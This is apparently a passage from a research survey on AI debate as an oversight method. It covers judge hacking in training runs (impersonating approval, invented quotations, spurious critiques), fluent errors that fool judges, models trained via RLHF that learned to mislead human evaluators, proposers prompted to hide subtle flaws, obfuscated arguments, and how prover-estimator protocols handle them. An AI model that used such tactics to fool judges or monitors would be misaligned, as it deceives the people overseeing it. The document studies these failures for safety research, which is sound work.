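| Kenton and colleagues, ordinary judge and critic | Pointing out skipped steps, nitpicking | Unlimited solutions against critiques of at most 150 words |
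| Kenton and colleagues, weakened judge and critic | Bluffing, invented quotations | Unlimited solutions, but the judge believed many false critiques |
| Qwen debaters, Llama judge | Spurious critiques, back-stabbing | Messages of up to 768 tokens, and a judge that rejected most proposals |
| Arnesen and colleagues | More quotation | Two speeches about a text that the opponent could search |

The DeepMind runs gave the proposer the most room for an obfuscated argument, because it could write a solution of any length and the critic had at most 150 words to explain what was wrong. But the critic could search for the flaw in private for any length of time. The word limit also made it nearly impossible for the critic to use an obfuscated argument against a correct solution.

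Contest problems make it harder for an obfuscated argument to win. The judge could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself, and the verdict depended only on the final answer. A critic that couldn't find the error could therefore still win by giving a short, correct solution with a different answer. The honest debater in the RSA-2048 example had no proof that was as easy for its judge to check.

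In the runs described so far, debaters never split a claim into smaller claims and debated one of them. The judge always saw the whole solution or speech, so a debater couldn't benefit from the judge checking only one step in 200. An obfuscated argument would have had to fool a judge who read all of it, which is harder than what human debaters had to do at OpenAI.

One small experiment did split up the claims. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained two copies of Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, on questions about stories. A prover divided a claim into parts, and an estimator gave the probability that each part was true. The prover then chose a part to divide further, ideally one where the estimator was badly wrong. At the end, a much stronger model checked the last remaining claim.

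This method is meant to prevent obfuscated arguments from winning, but Guan and Hou found that the debaters either exploited weaknesses in the estimator or settled into uninformative play. Unlike the frozen judges in the other runs, the estimator learned from the stronger model's answers throughout training, so debaters can exploit an evaluator even as it changes. However, such a small model may be unable to construct a convincing obfuscated argument, and anyone with the story can look for evidence against a false claim. The result is therefore better evidence about how easily a weak evaluator is fooled than about obfuscation.

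Kenton and colleagues came closest to testing hidden flaws directly. In some runs, they prompted the proposer to give wrong answers and to hide a subtle mistake in its solution. The prompt suggested solving the problem privately first, then introducing one error, such as a wrong sign, and checking that this changed the answer. At first the solutions contained obvious gaps, and in at least one the proposer admitted that the solution was supposed to be wrong. As described earlier, the proposer then learned to solve the problems correctly instead.

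This is encouraging for problems that a debater can solve. It is weaker evidence about problems the debater can't solve, where a flawed argument may be the only way to earn reward. A single wrong sign is also much easier to find than the error in an obfuscated argument.

The true answers didn't help the researchers recognise obfuscation either, because they show which wrong solutions the judge accepted, but not which step was false or whether the critic could have found it. Kenton and colleagues say they don't fully understand which kinds of hacking debate prevents, or why its accuracy levelled off below that of the run with true answers.

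The stable accuracy rules out obfuscation as the proposer's main strategy, because the judge would then have accepted many more wrong answers and proposal accuracy would have dropped. Occasional obfuscation could still have gone unnoticed. If the proposer had used it in one debate in 50, accuracy would have fallen by at most two percentage points, about the difference between peak accuracy with and without a critic.

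Debaters in the shorter runs may have missed rare strategies. The Qwen team ran 512 debates per training step, so 100 steps contain only about 51,000 debates.

### What the runs show about order

The training runs support the first half of the prediction, that debaters find easy judge exploits early. In the DeepMind run, impersonation was nearly universal before the proposer was a third of the way through training, and a weaker judge made hacking faster. In the Qwen run, spurious critiques had badly reduced the judge's accuracy within about 100 steps.

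Kenton and colleagues also repeated some of the training with a fifth of the problems. A model that learned from true answers did much better on the problems it had practised than on new ones, and the gap was smaller for a model that learned from the judge without a critic. The researchers conclude that ways of persuading the judge carry over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill does. This fits the idea that these exploits spread quickly because they work on many questions.

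The second half of the prediction, that obfuscated arguments come later, remains untested. The DeepMind runs with an ordinary judge and a word limit come closest to testing it, since no simple trick won most debates and accuracy stayed high. They show that, at least on contest mathematics, obfuscated arguments don't immediately make accuracy collapse once an easy exploit is closed.

Researchers could learn more from the transcripts of such runs without further training. They could take wrong solutions that the judge accepted early and late in training, and give a critic much more time to find the flaws. They would need to use the same critic for both groups, so that changes in its skill didn't affect the comparison. If the critic still missed a larger share of the flaws in the later solutions, the proposer might be moving towards obfuscation, even if overall accuracy looked stable.

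## Wrong answers that persuade without a visible trick, and which of them a critic catches

The tricks that spread in those training runs were mostly easy to recognise, such as fake approval from the judge, capital letters and invented quotations. But a judge can also accept a wrong answer that uses none of these tricks and is short, fluent and ordinary in tone, with one false step. Such an answer looks like an obfuscated argument to someone who sees only the verdict, because a false conclusion won and nothing in the style explains why. In most cases a critic could find the flaw quickly, but it is harder to say what remains after that.

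### Fluent errors that judges accept

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small Qwen models on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. The reward came from a frozen judge that saw the problem and the solution but not the correct answer, and replied "yes" or "no" without reasoning first. There was no critic. Eight different judges gave 12 pairs of model and judge, including these four:

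| Judge | Model trained | Answers accepted, start and step 150 | Answers correct, start and step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B | Qwen2.5 0.5B | 62%, 100% | 33%, 2% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen2.5 0.5B | 57%, 91% | 33%, 25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 0.5B | 47%, 58% | 33%, 33% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 66%, 78% | 61%, 61% |

Acceptance rose in all 11 pairs for which Wang recorded it, but average accuracy on new problems rose by no more than four percentage points in any pair. When training rewarded correct answers instead, the larger model gained 5.4 points, so the judges caused its lack of progress. The smaller model gained only 2.2 points, which could be due to chance. It may have been too weak to learn much in such a short run, but that doesn't explain why its accuracy fell with some judges.

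In one problem, Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The model correctly worked out 5, 8 and 28 but added them up to 31 instead of 41. The 7-billion-parameter judge accepted the answer.

An AI agent sorted 220 answers that judges had accepted but automatic marking had scored as wrong. In 127, the plan was wrong, for example because it left out a step. Another 54 contained an arithmetic slip, and 28 relied on a misreading of the problem. The wrong answers that judges accepted were usually shorter than the ones they rejected, so padding wasn't the cause.

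The models were already writing such answers before training. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted about 27 per cent of the smaller model's wrong answers before training and about 86 per cent late in training. In the growth model, how soon a strategy takes over depends largely on how common it is at the start, and plausible mistakes start out very common.

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found a similar pattern when a model judged itself. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answered GSM8K problems, judged its own answers, and then learned to prefer the ones it had accepted. Zhou used the answer key only to audit the results. After two rounds, the model accepted 94 per cent of its answers, up from 72 per cent, but the share that were correct stayed at about 20 per cent.

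Accuracy was this low because Zhou had the model answer with little reasoning. The gap between acceptance and accuracy depends heavily on how often the model is wrong. If *a* is the share of correct answers, *f* the share of wrong answers the judge accepts, and *m* the share of correct answers it rejects, then:

gap = (1 − *a*) × *f* − *a* × *m*

The gap therefore cannot exceed 1 − *a*. At 21 per cent accuracy the limit is 79 points, and the model reached about 74. When Zhou let the model reason at length, it started at 84 per cent accuracy, and the gap after training was only about 9 points. Fluent errors are therefore most dangerous on questions the model usually gets wrong.

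Using several judges didn't solve the problem. Zhou showed the trained model's answers to judges from three model families and counted an answer as accepted only if all three agreed. The panel accepted 55 per cent of the wrong answers, up from 44 per cent before training. That was the mildest of three runs, which averaged 65 per cent. When Zhou used the panel's verdict as the reward, the share of wrong answers the panel accepted rose from 41 to 73 per cent. A larger judge not used in training also became easier to fool.

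### Why these are not obfuscated arguments

A flaw is hard to hide in a four-line solution. Anyone can check all the sums in the answer about the pictures in a few seconds, whereas an opponent facing an obfuscated argument with one false step in 200 has to guess where to look.

The judge in Zhou's experiment could also have rejected nearly all of the errors. When a prompt told it to recompute each solution and reject anything uncertain, it still accepted 72 per cent of the wrong answers. When it had to write down its own answer before comparing, it accepted only 1.2 per cent. Its own answers were right 97 per cent of the time, so it had been able to solve the problems but hadn't done so.

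This shows only that the judge could tell the answers were wrong. As in the RSA-2048 debate, that isn't the same as finding the flaw. The difference hardly matters for school arithmetic, because anyone who knows an answer is wrong can find the mistake by checking every line.

Answering first also helps only judges that can solve the problem. Zhou tested this on programming problems by picking the program the judge liked best from 16 candidates. For a judge with 8 billion parameters, answering first cut the gap between its approval and the programs' real success rate from 38 to 23 points. For a judge with 1.7 billion parameters, the gap grew from 59 to 64 points. A judge that can solve the problem has little need for a critic, so debate matters most for judges that can't, and answering first doesn't help them.

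An older experiment with human evaluators comes closer to obfuscation. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models on rewards meant to imitate human approval. People had three minutes to check an answer about a long text, or ten minutes to check a program. Training barely made the models more accurate, but people accepted 65 per cent of wrong answers about the texts, up from 41 per cent, and 48 per cent of wrong programs, up from 30 per cent.

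The wrong programs had also become harder to read, with fewer functions and more tangled loops. Evaluators stopped following the logic and relied on a few tests of their own, which the programs often passed. One such program passed only 27 per cent of the benchmark's tests. An untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58 per cent, but it was easier to read and failed the evaluator's first test.

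Some of these flaws were nearly as hard for an evaluator with ten minutes to find as the false step in an obfuscated argument. A critic that can run dozens of tests would have caught many of them. Whether a flaw counts as obfuscated therefore depends on who is looking and for how long. Wen and colleagues gave their evaluators no opponent to help them find the flaws.

### What a critic removes and what it leaves

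A critic can remove an error only if it finds the error and the judge confirms it. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) describes a case where both happened. The task was to build a tree, a branching network of *n* points, whose subtree sizes add up to a given number *s*. The proposer's program rejected *s* as impossible only if it was smaller than *n*, but the smallest possible sum is 2*n* − 1. Without a critic, the judge retraced the examples from the task and accepted the program. When a critic was added, the judge checked *n* = *s* = 3, saw that the sum has to be at least 5, and rejected the program.

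If this happens often enough, wrong answers like the sum of 31 stop earning reward. Arcadia Alignment describes the proposer's ideal aim in debate as finding the answer that survives the strongest critique. Correct answers survive, but so do wrong answers with flaws that no critic can find. A good critic may therefore select for obfuscation, because as it catches more errors, a larger share of those left are ones it can't catch.

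But catching errors also raises the share of correct answers, and both effects can happen at once. Suppose the judge accepts every fluent answer unless the critic exposes it. The critic gets the judge to reject 80 per cent of the errors it can find, and nothing else. The table gives illustrative numbers for an easier and a harder set of questions.

| | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|
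| Correct answers at the start | 60% | 2% |
| Errors the critic can find | 30% | 90% |
| Errors nobody can find | 10% | 8% |
| Share of accepted errors nobody can find, without a critic | 25% | 8% |
| Share of accepted errors nobody can find, with a critic | 63% | 31% |
| Share of accepted answers that are correct, with a critic | 79% | 7% |
| Correct answers after long training with the critic | 86% | 20% |

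The last row follows from the replicator equation. Errors the critic can find get less reward and die out. Correct answers and errors nobody can find get the same reward, so their ratio stays at its starting value of 6 to 1 on the easier questions and 1 to 4 on the harder ones. Without the critic, all three kinds of answer would get the same reward and accuracy wouldn't change.

On the harder questions, the critic has made the proposer ten times as accurate, but four in five of the proposer's answers are now wrong in a way that nobody can show. A critic can therefore help a great deal and still leave mostly hidden errors. The outcome depends on whether correct answers or undetectable errors are easier for the proposer to produce, which the critic can't change.

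Under the ordinary policy gradient, when two strategies earn equal reward, the more common one also grows faster. Training would then end above 86 per cent on the easier questions and below 20 per cent on the harder ones.

However, correct answers and answers with hidden errors may not earn exactly the same reward. A critic that can't find a flaw may still win by presenting a short solution with a different answer, which favours the truth. But the critics in the DeepMind runs won votes by pointing out skipped steps. If a judge rejects one in ten correct solutions for being too brief, a wrong solution that spells out every step could earn more reward than a correct one.

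### Debates in which the critic could agree

Elasky and colleagues tested how an untrained critic affects judges' accuracy. The critic chose whether to agree or disagree with the proposer, so it had no reason to attack an answer it considered correct. They compared these debates with a format in which the proposer defended its answer unopposed, and scored judges on how well they identified both correct and incorrect answers.

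Debate raised this score by 14 to 16 points in three of the five pairings of debater and judge, though a simpler prompt for the judge cut one of these gains to about 7 points. In the same three pairings, the critic reduced the share of wrong answers that judges accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points, and judges rejected correct answers about as often as before. The optimistic side of the argument depends on critics having this effect.

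Most of the errors the judge missed were ones the critic had also missed. In the three pairings where debate helped, the judge's score came within three points of the critic's. When the critic was wrong, it usually approved a wrong answer rather than inventing a flaw in a correct one.

Elasky and colleagues tested the same debaters with two judges and two prompts. Without a critic, the judge's score ranged from 0.66 to 0.82, depending on the combination. With a critic, it was always about 0.83 to 0.85. A better judge or prompt closed much of this gap without a critic but added almost nothing with one, so the critic seems to have determined how high the score could go.

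This result only loosely fits the claim that the errors left after a critic's review are the ones it can't find. A flaw that one critic missed in one attempt may be easy to find with another attempt or a few more tests. The critic had no extra time to search, which one of the tests proposed earlier would require. The proposer also wasn't learning from the verdicts, so the experiment shows which errors the critic misses but not whether training would produce more of them.

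Elasky and colleagues think the theory of obfuscated arguments doesn't directly apply to their debates, because the theory assumes a different format and specific gaps in computing power. The practical problem can still arise, though, because the judge has little reason to reject a wrong program if no critic can find an input on which it fails.

In the two pairings where debate didn't help, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers. The judges also did less of their own checking when a critic was present. In a sample of correct verdicts, the judge gpt-oss-20B had done its own checking 82 per cent of the time when the proposer argued alone, but only 31 per cent in debates.

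In one of these debates, the proposer's program worked for every *n* from 1 upwards but failed for *n* = 0, and the critic said so. The judge drew up a table of checks, wrote incorrectly that the program had a line treating *n* = 0 as a special case, and accepted the program. The error survived even though the critic had found it, so not every error that survives a critic is obfuscated.

The rule that the critic has to be better than the judge is still a hypothesis, because the experiment included only five pairings. More capable pairings also did better in general, and the experiment can't fully separate that effect from the effect of the critic being better than the judge.

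### Selecting answers that survive critiques

The best-of-n experiments from Arcadia Alignment also optimize the proposer. For each of 28 questions, covering programming, formal proofs and visual puzzles, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 answers and 50 critiques of each answer. The researchers then calculated which answers a proposer optimized to win would pick, against either a typical critique or the most damaging of ten.

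A typical critique reduced judge hacking on both proofs and programming. Using the most damaging critique instead made no clear difference to average accuracy, so most of the benefit came from having any critic. For proofs, though, letting the proposer use the same amount of extra text to think worked better than debate.

Two programming questions show what selecting a stronger critique can and can't do. One was to find the average number of random steps needed to visit every point of a network with *N* arms of length *M*, starting from the centre. The proposer had guessed a formula that fitted one example. In a weak critique, the critic tested the formula on two arms of length 1, where it gives 6, and concluded after some faulty arithmetic that 6 was right. The judge gave the program a 59 per cent chance of being correct. In a stronger critique, the critic tried the same case but said the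 right answer was 4, which brought the judge's estimate down to zero.

The right answer is 5. The first step reaches one end, and each attempt to reach the other end from there takes two steps and succeeds half the time, which adds four steps on average. The case still refutes the formula, but the critic miscalculated and the judge didn't notice. The judge had to give a one-word verdict without reasoning. It might have accepted an equally faulty calculation against a correct program, so selecting for damaging critiques may partly select for convincing ones.

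In the other question, the program had to find the cheapest mix of two kinds of machine. It used a shortcut that works only if the cost falls steadily and then rises steadily as the number of one kind increases. Even the strongest critic couldn't produce an input that made the program fail, and selecting stronger critiques lowered accuracy on this question. The critic correctly objected that rounding can break the pattern, and its first example had costs of 9, 10 and 8, which rise before they fall. But it miscalculated the 10 as 7 and concluded that the shortcut worked there.

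This error survived the best available critique, but it wasn't obfuscated, because the critic had named the faulty part of the program and only needed to demonstrate the fault. Comparing the program with a slower, more reliable one on many small inputs would probably have done that, but the debaters had no hidden reasoning in which to try it. Arcadia Alignment notes that critics often listed several false flaws before reaching a real one, which made the judge suspicious.

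Stronger critiques produced no clear gain, but this is only weak evidence about whether critics select for obfuscation, because 50 answers per question would rarely include a strategy that starts out rare. The researchers also say that their method can't detect small benefits from a better critic, and that such benefits may appear only after a proposer has learned to beat the ordinary critic. A follow-up analysis suggests that extra critiques help mainly through averaging their effect on the judge, which reduces noise, rather than through picking the harshest.

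### Fixed critics and critics that learn

The benefit from an ordinary critic seems to conflict with Kenton and colleagues' finding that training against a frozen critic worked no better than training without one. One possible explanation is that best-of-n can select an answer whose error a particular critique missed, but the proposer doesn't learn from this what kind of error the critic tends to miss. In training, the proposer can learn to exploit the frozen critic's weaknesses as well as the frozen judge's.

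If this explanation is right, a critic has to keep learning so that errors it used to miss stop earning reward. But it is untested. The two teams used different models and tasks, and the frozen-critic runs were preliminary. The untrained critic may also have failed for simpler reasons, such as conceding too often, as the DeepMind critic did early in training.

A critic that learns can also stop improving. Kenton and colleagues checked for this by having proposers debate critics from slightly earlier and later in training. The critic clearly improved for about the first quarter of the run, and the proposer for about the first 40 per cent. The proposer therefore spent most of the run facing a critic that was no longer clearly improving, yet the proposer's accuracy held steady. On contest mathematics, at least, the proposer didn't learn to exploit the critic's remaining weaknesses on a large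 scale.

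## Why splitting a question into parts exposes the judge's errors as well as hidden flaws

The judges in most of these experiments read whole solutions, which works only when the solutions are short enough. Recursive debate is meant to remove that limit by narrowing the dispute to one small claim, as in the prime-counting debate.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a large change to a program. The critic claims one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The proposer traces the function step by step to show the value is right. The critic then disputes a single step, a call to a library function. The proposer cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that the program uses a different version of the library. The judge only has to look up which version is installed.

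Suppose every claim splits into ten parts and the debate goes through three splits. The full argument ends in 1,000 small claims, but the debaters write out only 30 claims and the judge checks one small claim. Doubly-efficient debate, an alternative, avoids recursion by making the debaters write out the full argument. For the program, they would have to write documentation detailed enough to answer every plausible objection in advance.

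The saving also makes recursive debate well suited to obfuscated arguments. As in the RSA-2048 debate, a critic may be able to detect that the answer is wrong without being able to locate the error. If only one of the 1,000 small claims is false, a critic that has to choose at random reaches it, on average, in one debate out of 1,000.

### One misjudged claim can be enough

Suppose the judge gets 1 per cent of small claims wrong, independently of one another. An argument with 100 claims has a 63 per cent chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of containing at least one that the judge would get wrong. With 1,000 claims, only about 1 argument in 23,000 contains no such claim. To keep the chance of any error in 1,000 claims to 5 per cent, the judge could get only about 1 claim in 20,000 wrong.

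These errors matter because the debaters choose which claim the judge sees. If the claim were chosen at random, the judge would still be right 99 per cent of the time. But a critic attacking a correct answer wins if it can lead the debate to a true claim that the judge will reject. If the critic recognises such claims only when they appear in the last split, it has ten to choose from, and the judge would reject at least one of them in about 10 per cent of debates. A critic that can also predict which earlier parts lead to such claims could win almost every time.

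A proposer with a wrong answer has even more control, because it writes the claims. Suppose the judge mistakenly believes that a library function returns its results in ascending order. The proposer can defend a faulty program by making its argument depend on that belief. An honest critic will find the false claim and bring it to the judge, but the judge will rule for the proposer. Because the critic found the flaw, the failure comes from the judge's error and not from an obfuscated argument.

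Real judges' errors aren't independent. A judge that misreads one claim about sorting will probably misread others. Because errors cluster this way, they are rarer in arguments about other subjects but easier for debaters to learn and reuse. Clustering also means that a judge's accuracy on ordinary questions may be a poor guide to its accuracy in debates, because trained debaters may steer towards unusual questions that it gets wrong much more often.

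### Letting the critic overrule the judge

Irving first asks whether the result would be safe if the judge checked every branch of the argument. He then asks separately whether training with debate produces that result. If judges are systematically biased, the result of the full check can be unsafe, and a debate that reproduces it perfectly won't make it safe.

Irving's proposal for tolerating such errors assumes that the judge is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. The critic chooses a rule that picks out at most a fraction ε of questions, and may replace the judge's answer to any of them with any other answer. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, the proposer can win only with an argument that survives every such set of replacements. An argument that depends on one mistaken belief about sorting would fail, because the critic could overrule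 the judge on that point.

The rule is too large to write down, so a saved copy of the critic is used in its place, much as saved copies answered questions in cross-examination. The copy decides whether to overrule the judge on each question, without remembering earlier ones. Testing it on a sample of questions shows whether it overrules the judge too often. But the copy also has to handle questions that the debate hasn't reached yet, which may be hard for a critic with limited computing power.

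The effect of ε also depends on which questions it refers to. If it means 1 per cent of everything people normally ask, a critic that knows the topic could choose "all questions about this program", stay well below the limit, and defeat even an honest proposer. If it refers to the questions that come up in trained debates, the trainer can observe them, but the debaters influence which ones come up. The right value of ε is also hard to measure without known answers. One suggestion is to raise it until the protocol starts rejecting too many useful arguments, then lower it slightly.

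### How prover-estimator debate works

Irving's proposal deals with judge errors. Prover-estimator debate deals with obfuscated arguments by no longer requiring the critic to find the flaw. A prover takes the proposer's role and an estimator takes the critic's. Each round has four steps:

1. The prover states whether the estimator's current probability for the claim under debate is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into parts.
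2. The estimator gives probabilities for the parts, including how likely they are to be true together.
3. The protocol works out what these probabilities imply for the original claim. If they differ from the earlier estimate, the prover gains reward for having named the right direction and loses reward for the wrong one.
4. The prover chooses the part to debate next.

In the last round, the judge's answer replaces the estimator's probabilities. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. The prover also earns an opening reward, which is larger on average when the estimator's first estimate agrees more closely with the prover's answer.

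Suppose the prover makes a false claim and splits it into ten parts that all have to be true. One part is false, and neither side can tell which. The estimator correctly calls the main claim false and gives each part a 90 per cent chance of being true, assuming exactly one is false. The judge can determine directly whether each part is true. If the prover picks a part and says the estimate is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 one time in ten, which averages zero. Saying the estimate is too high also averages zero. In an ordinary recursive debate, the same false claim would have won nine times in ten.

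A prover that knew which part was false could beat these estimates. The protocol therefore relies on the prover and the estimator having similar abilities, as two copies of one model might.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover can guarantee itself a minimum average reward against any estimator, provided that it can answer every part correctly and that its argument is stable, a condition explained below. They also prove that for every strategy the prover might use, some estimator limits the prover's average reward to roughly what its share of correct answers earns, plus a small error. A trainer could therefore tell from the prover's average reward whether training had worked. A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the main theorem caused by an earlier version's definition of stability.

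The second result shows that a suitable estimator exists, but it doesn't show that training will find one. The proof builds the estimator by repeatedly correcting its probabilities against the truth, which nobody could do in practice because computing the truth would take exponential time. The estimator's size also grows in proportion to q × 2^(3q), where q is the number of parts. This factor is 128 for two parts and about 11 billion for ten.

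The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions. It assumes that the prover commits to a strategy and the estimator then finds the best response to it, which game theorists call a Stackelberg equilibrium. Ordinary training, in which both debaters keep changing, may not reach that equilibrium.

### What the stability assumption excludes

The same ten-part example shows why honest arguments need to be stable. Suppose the main claim and all ten parts are true, but the estimator labels the main claim false and again gives each part a 90 per cent chance. The prover can say "too low" and gain 0.1 every time. With 200 parts, the estimator could give each one a 99.5 per cent chance and still be completely wrong about the main claim, but the prover would gain only 0.005 each time.

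Stability limits how much small errors can add up. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ × ε. If all *q* parts have to be true, ρ equals *q*. Suppose instead that an argument claims most studies support a drug, and two-thirds of them do. Overturning that majority means reversing a sixth of all studies, or a quarter of the supporting ones. If a random quarter of the supporting studies were reversed, each would have a 25 per cent chance of being wrong and the claim would always fail, so ρ is 4, whether there are 60 studies or 6,000.

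Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that judges should distrust arguments that depend on many imprecise judgements all being exactly right. Arguments must be stable in this sense for the protocol to be useful, but not for it to be safe. A correct argument that is too fragile loses along with the false ones, because the protocol provides no way to distinguish them. For claims that need exact reasoning, they suggest requiring proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, and using debate only for claims that rest on uncertain evidence.

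Barnes thinks the result shouldn't much change anyone's view of how serious obfuscated arguments are for recursive methods. A protocol could always be safe by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated, so the hard part, in her view, is accepting honest arguments that are long and fragile. She doesn't think the new protocol solves her original examples. The honest physics argument, for example, had around 30 claims. If every claim had to hold, an estimator could call the conclusion false while giving each claim a 97 per cent chance. The actual debates ended in gaps of about that size.

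The argument for a larger change of view is that an obfuscated argument no longer has to win. Trainers previously risked rewarding false answers, whereas now the main drawback is that some true answers go unrewarded. This is an improvement if most important questions have stable arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect that evidence in science and law often provides such arguments, but they leave open how many problems have them. Several studies may also look independent but rely on the same faulty data, so one error would overturn all of them.

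Later results make it less likely that better rules alone will remove the stability requirement. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. The proposer splits the claim into parts and states an answer for each. The critic can win at once by showing that the argument is too sensitive to errors. Otherwise, the critic picks a part at random, favoring parts that matter more to the conclusion.

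If the proposer counts 50 of 99 papers as supporting a claim, a single error would overturn the majority, so the critic can object that the argument is too sensitive. If the proposer counts two-thirds as supporting it when there is no majority, at least a quarter of the papers it counted don't support the claim, so picking one of them at random exposes a false statement at least one time in four. If a random pick exposes a false statement at least one time in ρ at each split, a lying proposer loses at least one debate in ρ*ᵈ* over *d* splits. With ρ = 4 and three splits, that is 1 in 64, compared with about 1 in 970,000 if only one of 99 parts were false at each level.

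The critic doesn't have to know which parts are false, and the guarantee holds for each question, not just on average. Honesty is also each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, which should be easier to train towards than a Stackelberg equilibrium.

But Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it can only ask the judge questions, without seeing how the judge reaches its answers. Any reliable protocol of this kind needs a number of judge answers at least proportional to ρ*ᵈ*. When every step has to hold, that means checking a fixed share of the argument. This supports Barnes's concern about fragile arguments, though Li and colleagues leave open whether a protocol could make better use of what the critic knows.

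The same limit appears without a second debater. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) design protocols in which a single system proves its answer to a checker. One kind works when a small share of wrong judge answers cannot change the result. They cite an earlier proof that no efficient protocol of this kind works for every computation, because the result may depend on every answer being right. They suggest adding redundancy by rephrasing questions or asking several people.

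### Stable arguments still depend on the judge

A stable argument can still hold when a few of its parts are false. But a recursive debate may end with the judge checking only one part, and if the judge gets that part wrong, the mistake can still decide the debate. Both prover-estimator debate and the protocol from Li and colleagues treat the judge's final answer as correct.

If a judge rejects true claims whenever they sound negative, the prover in prover-estimator debate can give a wrong answer and steer towards a true part that the judge will reject. If the estimator gives that part a high probability, the judge contradicts the estimate and the prover gains. If the estimator predicts the judge's error and gives a low probability, and the conclusion depends on that part, the low probability conflicts with the estimator's earlier, correct estimate of the main claim, and the prover gains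 from the inconsistency. If the estimator avoids the conflict by giving a wrong estimate of the main claim from the start, the prover earns the opening reward for its wrong answer.

The random choice in the protocol from Li and colleagues offers some protection if the trainer makes that choice. A dishonest critic then can't steer towards the one true claim that the judge gets wrong. A lying proposer also needs more than one lucky judge error, because a stable argument for a false conclusion has to contain many false parts. To avoid being caught, the proposer needs a type of false claim that the judge regularly accepts.

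Random judge errors can hide much of the difference in reward between honesty and lying. With ρ = 4 and three splits, a judge that never errs might catch a liar in only 1.6 per cent of debates. If the judge gets 1 per cent of small claims wrong at random, an honest proposer loses 1 per cent of debates and the liar loses about 2.5 per cent. A model could still learn from this difference given enough debates. Systematic errors are worse because running more debates with the same judge repeats them.

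### Which failure a debater would meet first

A critic attacking a correct answer reaches the judge's errors first, because every part of a sound argument is true and has no flaw to find. An untrained critic would sometimes happen upon a claim that the judge gets wrong. If the judge makes the same kind of mistake on many questions, the critic would learn from its rewards to steer towards such claims.

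The order of the two failures is less clear when the proposer's answer is wrong. The proposer can win because the critic picks the wrong part or because the judge accepts the false one. The table assumes an ordinary recursive debate with three splits, one false part in each, and a judge that accepts 1 per cent of false small claims. It leaves out the rare cases where the judge rejects a true claim.

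| Critic's chance of picking the false part at each split | Proposer wins because the critic missed it | Proposer wins because the judge erred |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (guessing among ten) | 99.9% | 0.001% |
| 90% | 27% | 0.7% |
| 99% | 3.0% | 1.0% |
| 99.9% | 0.3% | 1.0% |

Unless the critic is extremely reliable, flawed arguments win more often because the critic misses the flaw than because the judge makes an error. The proposer doesn't have to learn anything for this to happen, since an ordinary mistake is enough. With a weaker judge that accepts 10 per cent of false small claims, judge errors become the more common cause once the critic picks the flawed part about 97 per cent of the time.

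As the critic improves, arguments with flaws it misses should win less often, and a larger share of those that still win will have flaws that no available critic can locate. Exploiting judge errors that recur across many questions is probably still easier to learn than hiding flaws, but recursion narrows the gap because a hidden flaw no longer has to get past a judge who reads the whole argument. On questions where both debaters can tell that an answer is wrong but not where the argument fails, obfuscated arguments could win from the first training step.

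Very little training evidence bears on this. Guan and Hou describe their experiment as the first to train models in prover-estimator debate. They report exploitation of the estimator, but it is hard to see in their measurements. The prover's outputs stayed close to those of the starting model, and its average reward stayed mostly negative. The estimator's accuracy fluctuated around 60 per cent without clearly improving.

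Larger models with 3 and 8 billion parameters did no better. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the parts had little to do with the claim they were meant to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50 per cent throughout. Guan and Hou also kept the debates shallow and didn't measure obfuscation. The experiment therefore shows that small models struggle to learn the protocol at all, but it doesn't show which failure a capable debater would reach first. Guan and Hou recommend making the final judge's answers reliable and training the estimator separately before testing for obfuscated arguments.

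## Whether patching cheap exploits leads to honesty or to obfuscation

Developers usually make a judge more reliable by patching exploits. When they notice a trick that wins debates, they change the judge, the rules or the reward to stop it. The patch takes reward away from that trick, but it doesn't determine whether debaters turn next to honest play, obfuscated arguments or another cheap exploit.

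### What a patch does in the growth model

Suppose a cheap exploit wins 80 per cent of debates, obfuscation 70 per cent and honest play 60 per cent. In the growth model, the exploit would take over if left unpatched. Suppose a patch cuts its win rate to 45 per cent when it has spread to about half of all debates. At that point, honest play makes up nearly all of the other half, and obfuscation appears in one debate in a million.

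The exploit now shrinks, and after 20 time units honest play accounts for 95 per cent of debates. Obfuscation also grows, because it wins ten more debates per hundred than honest play. But it starts 500,000 times rarer than honest play, so it takes ln(500,000) / 0.1, or about 130 time units, to overtake it. At 100 units obfuscation accounts for only 4 per cent of debates, and at 160 units for 95 per cent. A trainer who examined the debater between 20 and 100 units would conclude that the patch had led to honesty.

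How long honest play survives depends on how often obfuscation wins once the patch is in place:

| Obfuscation's win rate after the patch | When it overtakes honest play |
|---|---|
| 75% | About 87 time units |
| 70% | About 130 time units |
| 65% | About 260 time units |
| 55% | Never |

So a patch can stop its exploit completely and still do harm if it also makes hidden flaws harder to expose. Delaying the patch also does harm, because while the exploit dominates, obfuscation keeps gaining on honest play even as it loses ground to the exploit. If the trainer waits another 50 time units before patching, obfuscation overtakes honest play 50 units sooner after the patch. The exploit also takes longer to fade, so honest play leads for only about 15 units.

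Kovařík and Carey propose measuring a debate design by the accuracy of its most persuasive answer. By that standard, the patch in this example achieves nothing, because the most persuasive strategy is the exploit before the patch and obfuscation after it. Yet a run that stops after 100 time units produces a mostly honest debater. Their measure describes the result of unlimited training, but developers also need to know the result of a run of a given length.

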